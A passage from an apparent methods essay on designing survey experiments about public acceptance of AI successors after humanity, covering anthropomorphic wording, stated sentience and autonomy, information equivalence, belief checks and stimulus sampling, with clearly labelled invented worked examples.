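A Bayes factor of 1 favors neither hypothesis. The researchers treated values above 3 as moderate evidence for no effect and values above 10 as strong evidence. With both kinds of AI combined, the Bayes factor was 7.1 for losing control over AI, 9.2 for AI replacing human workers and 8.2 for AI's overall impact on society. Someone who began with even odds should now be about 88 percent confident that style has no effect on views about control. Twelve of the 13 outcomes favored no effect, and the result for whether AI will match human teachers was inconclusive.

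These figures depend on the researchers' assumption that any effect would usually be within half a point on a five-point scale. Smaller effects are harder to rule out. The evidence is also weaker for language models alone, where the factor for losing control was only 1.9. This matters because a successor is more likely to develop from a language model than from a system that recommends films.

The warnings changed some answers after a single reading session. People who read them rated AI's impact on society 0.4 points worse on a five-point scale and had less faith in safety testing. The Bayes factors in favor of a change were about 147,000 and 37, respectively. But only these two of the 13 outcomes had clear evidence of a change, so the warnings don't prove that the experiment could have detected an effect of style on the other 11. Views about AI replacing workers, for instance, apparently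 didn't change in any group.

For loss of control, the result for the warnings was inconclusive, but the averages suggest why.

| Text | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like | 3.17 | 2.88 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain | 3.23 | 2.81 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like | 3.19 | 2.44 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain | 3.18 | 2.49 | −0.69 |
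| Warnings | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 |

*Average agreement with statements about humans losing control of AI, from Hou and colleagues' data.*

Agreement fell in every group, probably because the statements used after the reading were harder to agree with. One of the earlier statements was that AI can influence people's opinions, while one of the later ones was that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. The change within one group is therefore hard to interpret, but the groups can still be compared. Agreement fell least among people who had read the warnings. It also fell about 0.37 points less among people who had read about language models than among people who had read about recommendation systems. The difference between the human-like and plain versions, averaged over both topics, was only 0.03 points. Hou and colleagues did not test the difference between topics, but it suggests that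 people's fears depend much more on which AI they have just read about than on whether the text says it "thinks" or "processes".

All the texts were about present systems, and none of the questions concerned succession. "Replacement" in this experiment meant AI doing the work of doctors and teachers.

### Saying that an AI feels or governs itself

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) varied the stated capacities of Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant", in four preregistered experiments with 2,702 US adults. Participants read that Corion was or was not autonomous, meaning able to govern itself, or that it was or was not sentient.

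A list of seven facts and a short story about a cool breeze described each version of Corion. The autonomous Corion turned itself on when the breeze came and decided to read about wind instead of doing math. The version without autonomy stayed off until somebody needed a calculation. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze, and the version without sentience felt nothing. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

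The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. The third and fourth varied both, so participants read about an AI with both capacities, one or neither. The table shows the effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Outcome | Autonomy, exp. 1 | Sentience, exp. 2 | Autonomy, exp. 3 | Sentience, exp. 3 | Autonomy, exp. 4 | Sentience, exp. 4 |
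|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corion has a mind | 1.47 | 2.14 | 0.82 | 2.49 | 0.71 | 1.97 |
| AIs deserve good treatment | 0.44 | 0.24* | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Fairness applies to AIs | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.14* | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| AIs may harm people | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.02* | 0.11 | 0.06* |

*An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant. Values for experiments 3 and 4 are approximate conversions from the published test statistics.*

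Sentience clearly did more than autonomy to make people see a mind in Corion. The evidence that it also did more to increase moral consideration (second and third rows) is much weaker. That difference is clearest in the third experiment and small in the fourth, which had the most participants, and autonomy had the larger effects when each capacity appeared on its own. Across all four experiments, Pauketat and colleagues found a larger average effect for sentience (0.90) than for autonomy (0.70), but these averages combine effects on moral consideration with the much larger effects on perceived minds.

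Describing an AI as autonomous made it seem more harmful in every experiment in which the researchers varied autonomy, though the effects were small. Describing it as sentient did so only in the second experiment, where participants read nothing about autonomy. It had no such effect when the text said whether the AI, called Corion, was autonomous. In the second experiment, participants who read that Corion was sentient rated its autonomy about 37 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those who read that it was not. The researchers suspect that people feared the sentient Corion because they assumed it could act on its own.

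Participants also inferred sentience from autonomy. They rated the autonomous Corion about 30 points higher for sentience than the one without autonomy, although they had read nothing about its feelings. When the text covered both capacities, these side effects shrank from 1.64 to about 0.4 for sentience and from 1.30 to about 0.25 for autonomy. When a description mentions only one capacity, respondents evidently guess the other from it.

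In pilot studies by Pauketat and colleagues, people defined autonomy and sentience in their own words. They associated autonomy with independence and control, but sentience with much more, including free will, self-awareness and human-like intelligence. In a survey by Dreksler and colleagues, most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. Respondents may therefore infer feelings from a successor's achievements, such as writing great novels, even if the vignette's author meant to leave the question open.

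The experiments compared an AI that has a capacity with one that lacks it, so they don't show what people assume when a text doesn't mention the capacity. People could assume that an AI described only as "advanced AI" is like either of these or somewhere in between.

### Why style did little and capacities did more

Hou's and Pauketat's studies changed different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Reading that a chatbot "thinks" instead of "processes" teaches people nothing new about it, and 89 percent of Hou's participants had used a chatbot and could rely on their own experience. Pauketat's participants learned a surprising fact about Corion, that it enjoys a breeze.

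The two teams also asked about different things. The largest effects in Pauketat's experiments were on judgments about Corion's own mind, where people were partly repeating what they had just read. Effects were small on judgments about whether AIs may harm people, which is closer to Hou's questions, and there was no consistent effect on support for banning advanced AI. Hou's experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the 0.11 that autonomy had in Pauketat's fourth experiment.

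Style could still affect responses to a vignette about succession, because nobody has used a successor and respondents can't check the wording against experience. If a researcher writes that the successors "decide what to do with the Earth" and "treasure what we left behind", people may take both phrases as facts about what the successors can do and feel. The distinction between style and capacity, which is fairly clear for a chatbot, may mostly disappear for a successor.

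### A self-governing successor and a feeling successor

Suppose one group of respondents reads, "After humanity, the Earth is home to artificial beings that choose their own goals and make their own laws." Another reads, "After humanity, the Earth is home to artificial beings that enjoy music, miss absent friends and suffer when they are hurt." Both descriptions are about as abstract as "advanced AI", because neither gives the successors a body, a face or a history.

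If people react to successors as they reacted to Corion, the second group will attribute much more of a mind to them, and the first may find them slightly more threatening. That could make the second group's verdicts milder, but people could also find a world of feeling machines more disturbing. When Dreksler and colleagues asked directly, 59 percent of the public agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and 14 percent disagreed. This difference did not appear in Pauketat's experiments once the text specified whether the AI was autonomous, perhaps because each participant read about only one AI and had nothing to compare it with.

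The effect on verdicts might also be larger than the effect on moral consideration in Pauketat's experiments. Participants there read about Corion but answered the moral questions about AIs in general, whereas respondents to a succession survey judge the beings described to them. But Corion was a mistreated assistant, which invites sympathy that respondents may not feel for a population in charge of the planet.

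Autonomy is also harder to vary for a successor than for Corion. Once humans are gone, nobody is left to switch the successors on or give them orders, so respondents will probably assume that they govern themselves, however they are described. It is therefore more useful to compare self-governing successors that have feelings with ones that don't. In Pauketat's fourth experiment, an AI with both autonomy and feelings didn't lead participants to give AIs significantly more moral consideration than an AI with only one of these capacities. If the same holds for successors, describing them as having feelings could lead respondents to attribute much more mind to them but barely change their judgments about replacement.

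## Telling a reasonable response from a fault of the study

If people accept a humanoid successor more readily than a program, the picture may have misled them about something the researcher meant to hold constant, which would be a fault of the study. But a world of robots differs from a world of software, and people may have good reasons to prefer one. Which reasons are good depends on why a body should matter.

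### Three views of why a body matters

The capacities view, as we can call it, is that appearance is irrelevant once we know what a being can think and feel. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) gives this view some support by arguing that every being able to suffer has an interest in not suffering, and that this gives us a duty to relieve its suffering when possible. This argument applies equally to beings with and without faces. Someone who accepts the capacities view should therefore judge a happy population of robots and an equally happy population of programs the same way.

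A researcher who adopts this view has to state what the successors can do and feel, and check that respondents accept that description. Saying that the successors are sentient may not be enough. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that AI systems could have moral standing even if they never experienced anything. If so, when a vignette gives two successors the same feelings but doesn't state their goals, respondents may still imagine them differing in ways that matter.

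On the embodiment view, whether something has a body is evidence about whether it is conscious. In a University of Cambridge news article, the philosopher Tom McClelland describes skeptics who think consciousness needs biological processes in an "embodied organic subject", and that a silicon copy would only simulate it. Eric Schwitzgebel's book *AI and Consciousness* associates biological views with the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Ned Block. The essay *only what is alive can be conscious* quotes the Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman, who held that nobody can separate the brain's activity from the body and its surroundings. If bodies matter in this way, people who learn that a successor has one have a reason to think it more likely to feel, and perhaps to mind being replaced by it less.

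A metal humanoid isn't alive, so a strictly biological theory gives it no advantage over a program. A theory about sensing and acting in the world favors the humanoid over a program, but it favors a six-legged robot with equally good sensors just as much. Neither theory would explain a preference for the humanoid over the six-legged robot. A study that takes the embodiment view seriously should therefore include a machine-like robot with the same senses and skills as the humanoid, and ideally a living successor too.

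On the continuity view, likeness to humans matters in itself. People who want something human to continue after us may prefer successors who shake hands and sit down to dinner, even if they are certain that software would be just as happy. Their preference, like grandparents' hope that their grandchildren will speak their language, doesn't depend on a mistaken belief about anyone's mind.

If the successors are described as having the same minds, their bodies should still affect these respondents' judgments. Researchers should find out which kind of likeness to humans these respondents care about. To separate human culture from human form, a study could describe software that tells our jokes and keeps our holidays, and humanoid robots that have forgotten we existed. It could also show respondents both a humanoid and a program and ask whether the difference in shape should matter. Those who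 say no can't use the continuity view to defend a judgment that changed with the shape.

| View | Gap between robot and software when respondents think their minds are equal | Gap that arises because respondents think the robot feels more |
|---|---|---|
| Capacities | A bias | A fault of the study if it meant to equate their minds |
| Embodiment | Unexplained | Reasonable, if the body is of a relevant kind |
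| Continuity | Reasonable | Needs some other justification |

Researchers can leave open which view is right, but before collecting data they have to decide whether to measure the effect of a body together with everything it implies about the mind, or the effect of a body alone.

### What a picture changes besides the body

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, set out the condition that a study of a body alone has to meet. Two versions of a scenario are information equivalent if each respondent would hold the same background beliefs whichever version they read:

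*B*(robot version) = *B*(software version),

where *B* is any belief about the scenario apart from the one the researcher meant to vary. Random assignment doesn't guarantee this. It makes the two groups of people alike on average, but it can't stop them from drawing different conclusions from what they read.

In the main experiment, 3,080 Americans read about a country developing nuclear weapons and said whether they would support using force against it. Dafoe and colleagues randomly described the country as a democracy or not a democracy. They also asked participants about ten background features, including the country's region, wealth and main religion. In the basic version, which gave few details, the democracy label changed average beliefs about all ten. Participants thought a democracy was more likely to be rich, mostly Christian and allied with the United States, and any of these beliefs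 could have explained a reluctance to attack it.

Participants' assumptions were reasonable, since real democracies do tend to have these features. Respondents will also fill in missing details about successors, and the table lists some assumptions that might differ between a humanoid and a program. These entries are hypotheses, and the check questions have not been validated.

| Hidden difference | A humanoid picture may suggest | A description of software may suggest | Check question |
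|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience | Something that feels | Something that feels nothing | How likely is it that these beings can feel pleasure or pain? |
| Kindness | A helpful companion | An indifferent system | How would one of these beings have treated a human in trouble? |
| Numbers | A few individuals | Countless copies, or one vast mind | Roughly how many of these beings are there? |
| Conquest | An armed uprising | A gradual loss of control | How did humanity come to an end, and did these beings cause it? |
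| Culture | Homes and customs like ours | Nothing of ours | What remains of human language, art and customs? |

Dafoe and colleagues randomized the order of their questions and found no relevant order effects. Putting these checks after the verdict is still safer, because asking about conquest could suggest it to someone who had imagined a peaceful ending.

A difference on a check question doesn't always mean the study is at fault. Dafoe and colleagues advise asking about things that the varied feature could not itself affect. Having a body doesn't determine whether humanity died out peacefully, so if readers of the robot version imagine a war and readers of the software version don't, the comparison is contaminated. Sentience is harder to classify. On the embodiment view, a difference in believed sentience is part of what a body contributes, but a researcher who wants to hold minds constant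 has to treat it as contamination.

The experiment also compared ways of preventing such differences. Asking people to think of the situation as general, rather than about a specific country in the news, didn't help. Adding details about trade and alliances reduced the differences on those subjects and closely related ones, but not on religion or wealth. Giving the country's form of government an accidental cause worked best. In this version, a gunman shot the president of a fragile democracy, and either the president died and the army took over, or he survived and the country remained a democracy.

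A study of successors could borrow this idea. Its vignette might describe minds that have run as software for a century, and a storm that either destroys or narrowly misses the only factory able to build bodies for them. Respondents could then infer little from the presence or absence of bodies about how kind the minds are or how humanity ended. They might still think that the minds with bodies feel more, but this would be a belief about what bodies do, as the embodiment view holds, and not about which kinds of AI usually have them. However, respondents may pity the minds that lost their factory, and the story covers only successors that began as software.

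Failing a check doesn't prove that a study's conclusion is wrong. In the nuclear weapons experiment, every design led to the same broad result, that people are less willing to attack a democracy.

### When respondents do not believe the description

Researchers can equate two successors' minds by telling respondents that both can feel, but only if respondents believe it. Many people who read about "digital humans" did not. Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, suggests that people may think feeling requires flesh and blood, a soul or a natural origin. In the research on Emma, the imaginary AI colleague, 44 percent thought AI could never have feelings, 31 percent were unsure and 25 percent thought it possible. Someone in the largest group can read "these AIs can suffer", repeat it correctly and still judge the scenario as if the machines felt nothing.

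Their disbelief isn't clearly an error. McClelland sees no evidence that the right computation can produce consciousness, or that consciousness is essentially biological, so he recommends agnosticism. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, considers the direct question of whether AI can be conscious intractable for now, partly because no scientific theory of consciousness is universally accepted. Anyone who encountered a real successor would face the same uncertainty. A vignette that rules it out measures what people would think if they were certain, which is a legitimate question but differs from what they would think of a real successor.

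Stipulations can work fairly well. When Pauketat and colleagues described the assistant Corion as sentient, participants rated its sentience at 69 out of 100, compared with 6 when the description said it was not sentient. But 69 is well below what the description's "unlimited sensing capacities" would suggest, and calling Corion sentient also made it seem much more autonomous. Some participants may have been repeating what they had just read rather than reporting what they believed.

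A dispute about a different story shows why that distinction matters. In the story, an adult brother and sister sleep together once, use contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people still disapprove, and psychologists had taken this as evidence that people condemn things without reasons. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) asked 24 students to rate how believable the story was from 0 to 100. The students gave 83 to the siblings keeping their secret, but only 20 to the act having no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them.

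In a second study, an interviewer reminded students who disapproved that nobody in the story came to harm. The average number of reasons they gave fell from about two to 0.3, yet none of the 21 believed that the act would have no bad consequences. When the researchers pointed out this inconsistency to students, most of them said that they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to assume that no harm occurred. A researcher who had recorded only the stated reasons would have concluded that the students accepted that nobody was harmed.

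A survey about successors therefore needs two questions, though researchers often ask only one. Respondents should be asked "According to the description, can these beings feel?" to test whether they understood it, and "Setting the description aside, how likely is it that beings like these would feel anything?" to test whether they believed it. Someone who answers "yes" and "10 percent" has read carefully but isn't convinced. Royzman and colleagues' third study put four weeks between the moral question and the questions about belief, partly so that people would be less likely to adjust one answer to justify the other. A survey about successors could do the same with some respondents.

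### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Four groups of respondents rate how acceptable replacement would be, from 0 to 100. Each group reads a vignette about either humanoid robots or software, described as either sentient or unable to feel.

| Average acceptance | Humanoid | Software | Body effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience stated | 30 | 20 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| No sentience | 12 | 11 | 12 − 11 = 1 |

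A humanoid body raises acceptance by 10 points when the successor is described as able to feel, but by only 1 point when it isn't. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 10 − 1 = 9 points. This may seem to show that people want successors with human form, as long as those successors can feel.

Before accepting this, the researcher should look at the check on belief. If both groups that read about sentient successors put the chance of sentience at 45 out of 100, a difference in average belief can't explain the 10 points. Human likeness may be the reason, or another of the hidden differences, such as kindness. But suppose the humanoid group believed in sentience at 55 and the software group at 35. The two groups read the same statement, but the statement was more convincing about a robot. Suppose also that the groups that read about successors without feelings gave averages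 of 19 and 17. A single formula then reproduces all four results:

acceptance = 2.5 + 0.5 × believed sentience.

For the humanoid with stated sentience, this gives 2.5 + 27.5 = 30, and for the software 2.5 + 17.5 = 20. On this reading, people care about feelings and not at all about human form, but they more readily believe that a successor has feelings when it has a body. A supporter of the embodiment view could call that reasonable, while on the capacities view the study would have failed to equate the successors' minds.

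The formula fits, but it may still be false. Researchers often try next to adjust for belief statistically, by comparing robot readers and software readers who gave the same rating for sentience. This can badly mislead them, because they assigned the pictures at random but not the beliefs. Suppose half of each group are enthusiasts who like machines and half are skeptics who do not. In this version of the example, believing in sentience has no effect on acceptance. Enthusiasts give higher ratings for both sentience and acceptance, and a humanoid body adds 10 points to everybody's acceptance.

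| Sentience stated | Believed sentience | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, enthusiasts | 65 | 40 |
| Humanoid, skeptics | 45 | 20 |
| Software, enthusiasts | 45 | 30 |
| Software, skeptics | 25 | 10 |

The averages are the same as before, 55 and 35 for belief and 30 and 20 for acceptance. But the only people with equal beliefs are the skeptics who read about robots and the enthusiasts who read about software, both at 45. Comparing their acceptance gives a body effect of 20 − 30 = −10. The adjustment makes everyone seem to dislike a body that they all like, because it compares skeptics with enthusiasts.

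People may also decide to accept a successor first, then credit it with feelings to justify their decision. Dafoe and colleagues point out that statistical methods for estimating how much of an effect occurs through a belief need assumptions that are at least as strong as information equivalence and harder to check.

In *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) propose instead giving the information to some respondents and withholding it from others. In the example, this means adding humanoid and software groups that read nothing about sentience. If the body effect were 15 points in those groups and 10 points when sentience was stated, guesses about feelings would probably account for some of the difference. This comparison avoids sorting people by their own answers, but it still depends on respondents believing the statement and on the statement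 not changing their other beliefs.

### Aliens that differ in one respect

Much of the trouble comes from what people already think about machines. Mazor, Risoli and colleagues, in *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, avoided this by inventing aliens. In three experiments, 652 English-speaking adults read about pairs of species on a distant planet. In the second and third, the species in each pair were almost identical except for one fact, such as that only one could tell apart very similar shades of red. A fire then trapped a group of each species, and participants chose which group to save. They also rated how conscious each species was, without being given a definition of "conscious".

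The group with the feature always had 10 members. If a participant saved that group, the next participant saw one more alien in the other group, and if not, one fewer. Over about a hundred participants, the other group's size settles around the point where the two groups seem equally worth saving.

| Feature of the 10 aliens | Number of aliens without it that seemed equally worth saving |
|---|---|
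| Can tell similar shades of red apart | 16.2 |
| Can link a light to a treat that comes a second later | 14.6 |
| Recognize themselves in a mirror | 12.6 |
| Genes built from the same chemicals as human DNA | 12.2 |
| Eyes side by side, not one above the other | 11.1 |
| Red blood, not yellow | 10.9 |
| Two limbs, not five | 10.1 |
| Hide when caught stealing | 9.7 |

*Results of the second experiment, with 212 participants.*

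Features that made aliens seem more conscious usually made them seem more worth saving, though the two signs of self-awareness, the mirror and the hiding, raised that worth less than their effect on consciousness ratings would predict. The most striking result for anyone writing a vignette is in the first row, where color vision made 10 lives worth about 16 even though it seems to have little to do with morality. A researcher who mentions in passing that the robots "see in fine detail" but doesn't say the same of the software may change respondents' verdict.

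Human shape had little effect here, whereas a human-like body added 16 points in the conjoint experiment. People may care less about shape when both beings are plainly alive. The two species also differed only modestly in shape, and neither had an ordinary human body.

An experiment in the paper's supplement comes close to testing the three views of a body against one another. Participants read about three alien species that differed only in the color of their blood, and chose whether to save 10 aliens with red blood, 10 with yellow or 11 with green. Half of the 502 participants also read that the species were equally conscious and experienced the world in exactly the same way. Of these 251 people, 218 saved the larger, green-blooded group. Of the other 33 people, 29 chose red blood and 4 chose yellow.

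Most people therefore behaved as the capacities view recommends and chose according to the numbers. But slightly more people, 227 out of 251, did so in the comparison group, who read only that the aliens' blood had the same temperature. The 29 who did not may have valued likeness to humans for its own sake, or they may not have believed that consciousness was equal. Mazor and colleagues checked that participants knew blood color was the only difference, but not that they believed it. A question about belief could have started to separate these explanations, and a survey about replacement should include one.

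### What to compare an AI successor with

A study that includes only AI successors can show which of them people prefer, but not whether people object to machines, to strangers or to any end of humanity. Three more scenarios help separate these objections. In each, humanity should end in the same way and at the same speed as in the AI scenarios.

| Scenario | What a comparison with an AI successor can show |
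|---|---|
| No successor | Whether the AI makes humanity's end better or worse than if nobody followed |
| Biological human descendants | How much it matters that successors are living beings descended from us |
| Unfamiliar aliens | Whether people object to machines in particular or to any successor unrelated to us |

An average rating of 20 for software is hard to interpret unless the survey also includes a scenario with no successor. If an empty Earth also averages 20, respondents see no value in the software. If it averages 35, they consider the software worse than nothing, perhaps because it threatens something else they care about, such as wild animals. The vignette should state whether animals survive, since some people may otherwise imagine a lifeless planet and others one full of life.

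The descendants should differ from us enough to count as another species, or respondents will be judging the survival of humanity. They could be far-future people who have evolved so much that they could no longer have children with us. This scenario combines ancestry with biology, so we can't tell from a high rating which of the two people value. Adding aliens helps separate them, because aliens are alive but unrelated to us. If descendants get 60, aliens 30 and robots 30, ancestry probably matters more than being made of flesh. If aliens get 55 instead, the objection is mainly to machines.

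Aliens also make it easier to stipulate sentience. Mazor's participants rated their aliens' consciousness at 72 to 76 out of 100 on average, although they weren't told that the aliens were conscious. Researchers could describe aliens and software as having the same feelings, then ask participants how strongly they believe each description. If people accept the aliens more readily and also believe more firmly in their feelings, doubt about machine minds is a plausible but unproven explanation for the difference.

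Because of films, people expect aliens to invade, so the aliens in the vignette should arrive only after the last human has died of causes unrelated to them. The AI successors then need an equally innocent history, such as having stayed out of human affairs until nobody was left. The two populations also differ in origin, since aliens who settle on an empty Earth already existed, while AI successors may owe their existence to us. Respondents who value the creation of new happy lives could prefer the AI for that reason alone. The vignette can remove this difference by having both populations live elsewhere before they move to Earth.

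## Building a study that does not depend on one picture

Even if a researcher describes robots and software as having the same minds and the same innocent history, the result can still depend on the single picture used for each. Suppose 500 people read about humanoid robots that tend vineyards after humanity is gone, and 500 others read about programs that map the stars. If the first group finds replacement more acceptable, the reason may be the bodies or the vineyards. Surveying more people can't settle this, because everyone who reads about robots also reads about vineyards. The researcher needs to use many examples of each kind of depiction, a method called stimulus sampling.

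### One robot is a sample of one

In *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, Wells and Windschitl (1999) argue that an experiment with one example per category has a "functional sample size" of one, however many people take part. They illustrate this with research on whether jurors believe child witnesses. Some experiments found young children less credible than adults, some found them more credible, and others found no difference. The researchers had typically filmed one child and one adult, occasionally two of each, giving the same scripted testimony.

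Wells and two colleagues then filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, and had seven people judge each one's credibility. Credibility varied far more within each age group than between the groups. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult. The earlier experiments had mostly shown which particular child or adult was more convincing.

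Adding a second example helps less than one might expect. If children and adults are equally credible on average, two randomly chosen children still have a one in three chance of both scoring higher than two randomly chosen adults, or both scoring lower. Choosing a "typical" example is also risky. Wells and Windschitl doubt that the Rolling Stones and Beethoven are typical of rock and classical music, since both may be closer to the ideal than to the average. A famous film robot would be a poor choice for the same reason.

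A single example can also mislead researchers when only some respondents react to it. If religious people preferred the robots and other people had no preference, the vineyards might still explain the difference, because religious people may also feel differently about vineyards.

A whole line of research can suffer from this problem. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* gives the example of the "risky shift", the idea that groups take bigger risks than individuals do. Nearly all the research on it used one set of test problems, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative.

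The psychologist Herbert Clark described the statistical side of the problem in 1973. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, apply it to words, faces, therapists and anything else that participants respond to. Researchers routinely treat participants as a sample of the people they could have recruited. They should treat their examples as a sample too, or they will report significant effects that disappear with other examples. The examples needn't be drawn at random. According to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019), it is enough that the researcher could have chosen others.

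### How many examples a study needs

Suppose respondents rate replacement from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), and each reads one text. There are *m* texts about robots and *m* about software, with *n* people reading about each kind, split evenly among its texts. From Judd and colleagues' results for this design, the variance of the difference between the two average ratings is approximately

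variance = 2σ<sub>s</sub>²/*m* + 2σ<sub>e</sub>²/*n*.

Here σ<sub>s</sub> is the standard deviation of the average ratings that texts of the same kind would get if the whole population read every text, and σ<sub>e</sub> is the standard deviation of ratings among people who read the same text. The square root of the variance is the standard error, which shows how far the observed difference is likely to be from the true one. Dividing the observed difference by the standard error gives *z*, and researchers usually call a result significant if *z* is above 1.96.

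Take invented values of σ<sub>s</sub> = 0.4, σ<sub>e</sub> = 1.5 and *n* = 500, with robots scoring 0.5 points higher than software. A researcher who ignores the variation between texts uses only the second term:

standard error = √(2 × 1.5²/500) = √0.009 ≈ 0.095, so *z* ≈ 5.3.

This looks like overwhelming evidence. With one text per kind, however, the correct calculation is

standard error = √(2 × 0.4²/1 + 0.009) = √0.329 ≈ 0.57, so *z* ≈ 0.87.

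The result is no longer close to significant. With ten texts per kind, the variance falls to 0.032 + 0.009 = 0.041, so the standard error is 0.20 and *z* is 2.5.

| Texts per kind | People per kind | Standard error | *z* for a difference of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 500 | 0.27 | 1.85 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
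| 20 | 500 | 0.16 | 3.2 |

Adding respondents can't fix the study with one text per kind, because it shrinks only the second term. The first term stays at 0.32 however many people take part. The threshold for significance is also slightly higher than 1.96 when there are few texts. With ten per kind, it is about 2.10, so 2.5 is still significant.

If researchers ignore the variation between texts, a larger sample of readers makes false positives more common. If robots and software were equally acceptable on average, a study with one text about each and 500 readers per text would still find a statistically significant difference about 75 percent of the time. With 5,000 readers per text, that would rise to about 92 percent. If robots were 0.5 points more acceptable, about 12 percent of the smaller studies would find a significant preference for software, a reversal that Wells and Windschitl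 call a diametrical error.

The formula also implies that money is better spent on more texts than on more people. If the true difference is 0.5, a study with ten texts and 500 people per kind has about a 65 percent chance of detecting it. Doubling the number of people raises this to about 70 percent, while doubling the number of texts raises it to about 87 percent.

These results depend on σ<sub>s</sub>, which a researcher can't estimate from a single text. The invented value is fairly modest, since the choice of text accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in ratings of each kind. In an experiment on physical attractiveness that Judd and colleagues cite, the choice of face accounted for 26 percent of the variation. If texts about successors vary that much, ten per kind won't be enough.

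Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues that five to ten well-chosen examples can be more than enough, while earlier methods papers called for dozens or even hundreds. He thinks researchers should worry less about whether their examples are representative and more about whether each one works for the reason they think it does. Both concerns matter in studies of replacement. A claim that people prefer successors with bodies also covers texts the study didn't test, so the result should include the uncertainty about those texts. But using fifty robot texts instead of one wouldn't show whether people preferred the bodies or the vineyards if all fifty mentioned vineyards and the comparison texts didn't.

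### Define the range and draw the examples

The researcher should first list the successors the conclusion is meant to cover. "Humanoid robots" could include metal humanoids and androids, living in cities or in the wild, with or without families. "AI successors" would also have to include machine-like robots and several kinds of software. The headline has to be limited to the successors on the list.

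A broad conclusion also requires a decision about how much each kind counts. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that 58 percent of readers accept humanoid robots and 35 percent accept software. If a share *w* of the texts are about robots, overall acceptance is

58*w* + 35(1 − *w*) percent.

The overall figure exceeds 50 percent only if more than about 65 percent of the texts are about robots. The same public would therefore appear to accept AI successors in one study and reject them in another, only because the two studies used different mixes of texts. Nobody knows what the mix of AI successors will be in the future, so it is safer to publish a figure for each kind than a single figure for "AI".

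Researchers then need many texts or pictures of each kind. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, the paper behind Simonsohn's post, criticizes psychologists for usually choosing examples unsystematically and without recording how. It proposes "Mix-and-Match", which divides possible examples into groups and samples from each. For humanoids, the groups might combine appearance (metal or lifelike), setting (city or countryside) and way of life (work, family or art), with at least one text from each of the 12 combinations.

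Generative AI makes it easy to produce hundreds of texts. But a model given the same prompt every time may write the same cheerful story with different names, leaving the researcher with many texts but only one picture of AI successors. Using several models, prompts and human writers should produce more variety.

With enough texts, each respondent can read a different one. Ben-Michael and Branson (2026), in *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments*, prove that the ordinary standard error is then valid in large samples, provided that researchers draw each person's text independently. In the example above, 500 different texts per kind would give a standard error of about 0.098, slightly above the misleading 0.095 for one text. But researchers cannot tell how any particular text performed, since only one person read it. Using ten to twenty texts with many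 readers each makes the texts easier to inspect but gives a less precise average.

### Match the texts without making them all alike

If researchers simply ask an AI model for stories about robots and stories about software, the robot stories may describe friends and gardens while the software stories describe server racks. Adding more stories won't remove this difference, because the new ones will differ in the same way. The researchers have to match the two sets on length, tone and the facts they state, such as how humanity ended and how many successors there are.

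One way is to write each story twice. The vineyard story would have a version in which humanoids tend the vines and another in which software tends them through automatic sprinklers and pruning machines. Anything the two versions share then cancels out of the comparison. If *r* is the correlation between the average ratings of the two versions, the first term of the variance becomes

2σ<sub>s</sub>²(1 − *r*)/*m*.

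With ten stories and a correlation of 0.5, this term falls from 0.032 to 0.016. The standard error is then 0.16, the same as with twenty unmatched texts of each kind.

However, matching also limits how far the results generalize. Judd and colleagues note that researchers who study faces often edit out facial hair and other peculiarities, which makes effects easier to detect but limits the conclusion to faces without those features. Similarly, software that lives among vineyards, never copies itself and has exactly a million members would closely match the robots but may resemble few of the programs people would otherwise imagine.

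Ben-Michael and Branson turn this trade-off into a calculation. They describe each text by a long list of numbers that a language model derives from its content. They then choose how often to use each text so as to minimize, in simplified form,

(1 − α) × (gap between the two sets)² + α × (gap between one set and the target range)² + a penalty.

A gap is the distance between average descriptions. The researcher sets α between 0 and 1. A value near 0 favors robot and software texts that differ in little besides the body, while a value near 1 favors texts that represent the range the conclusion is meant to cover. The penalty helps keep the texts close to what the AI model would naturally write.

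Statistical adjustment cannot balance a feature that only one kind of successor has. If every software text mentions instant copying and no robot text does, the researcher can add texts about robots that copy themselves, remove copying from the software texts, or say that the study compares software that can copy itself with robots that can't. The last option may be the most honest, since copying is part of what makes software different.

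### Pilot the texts by asking what people imagined

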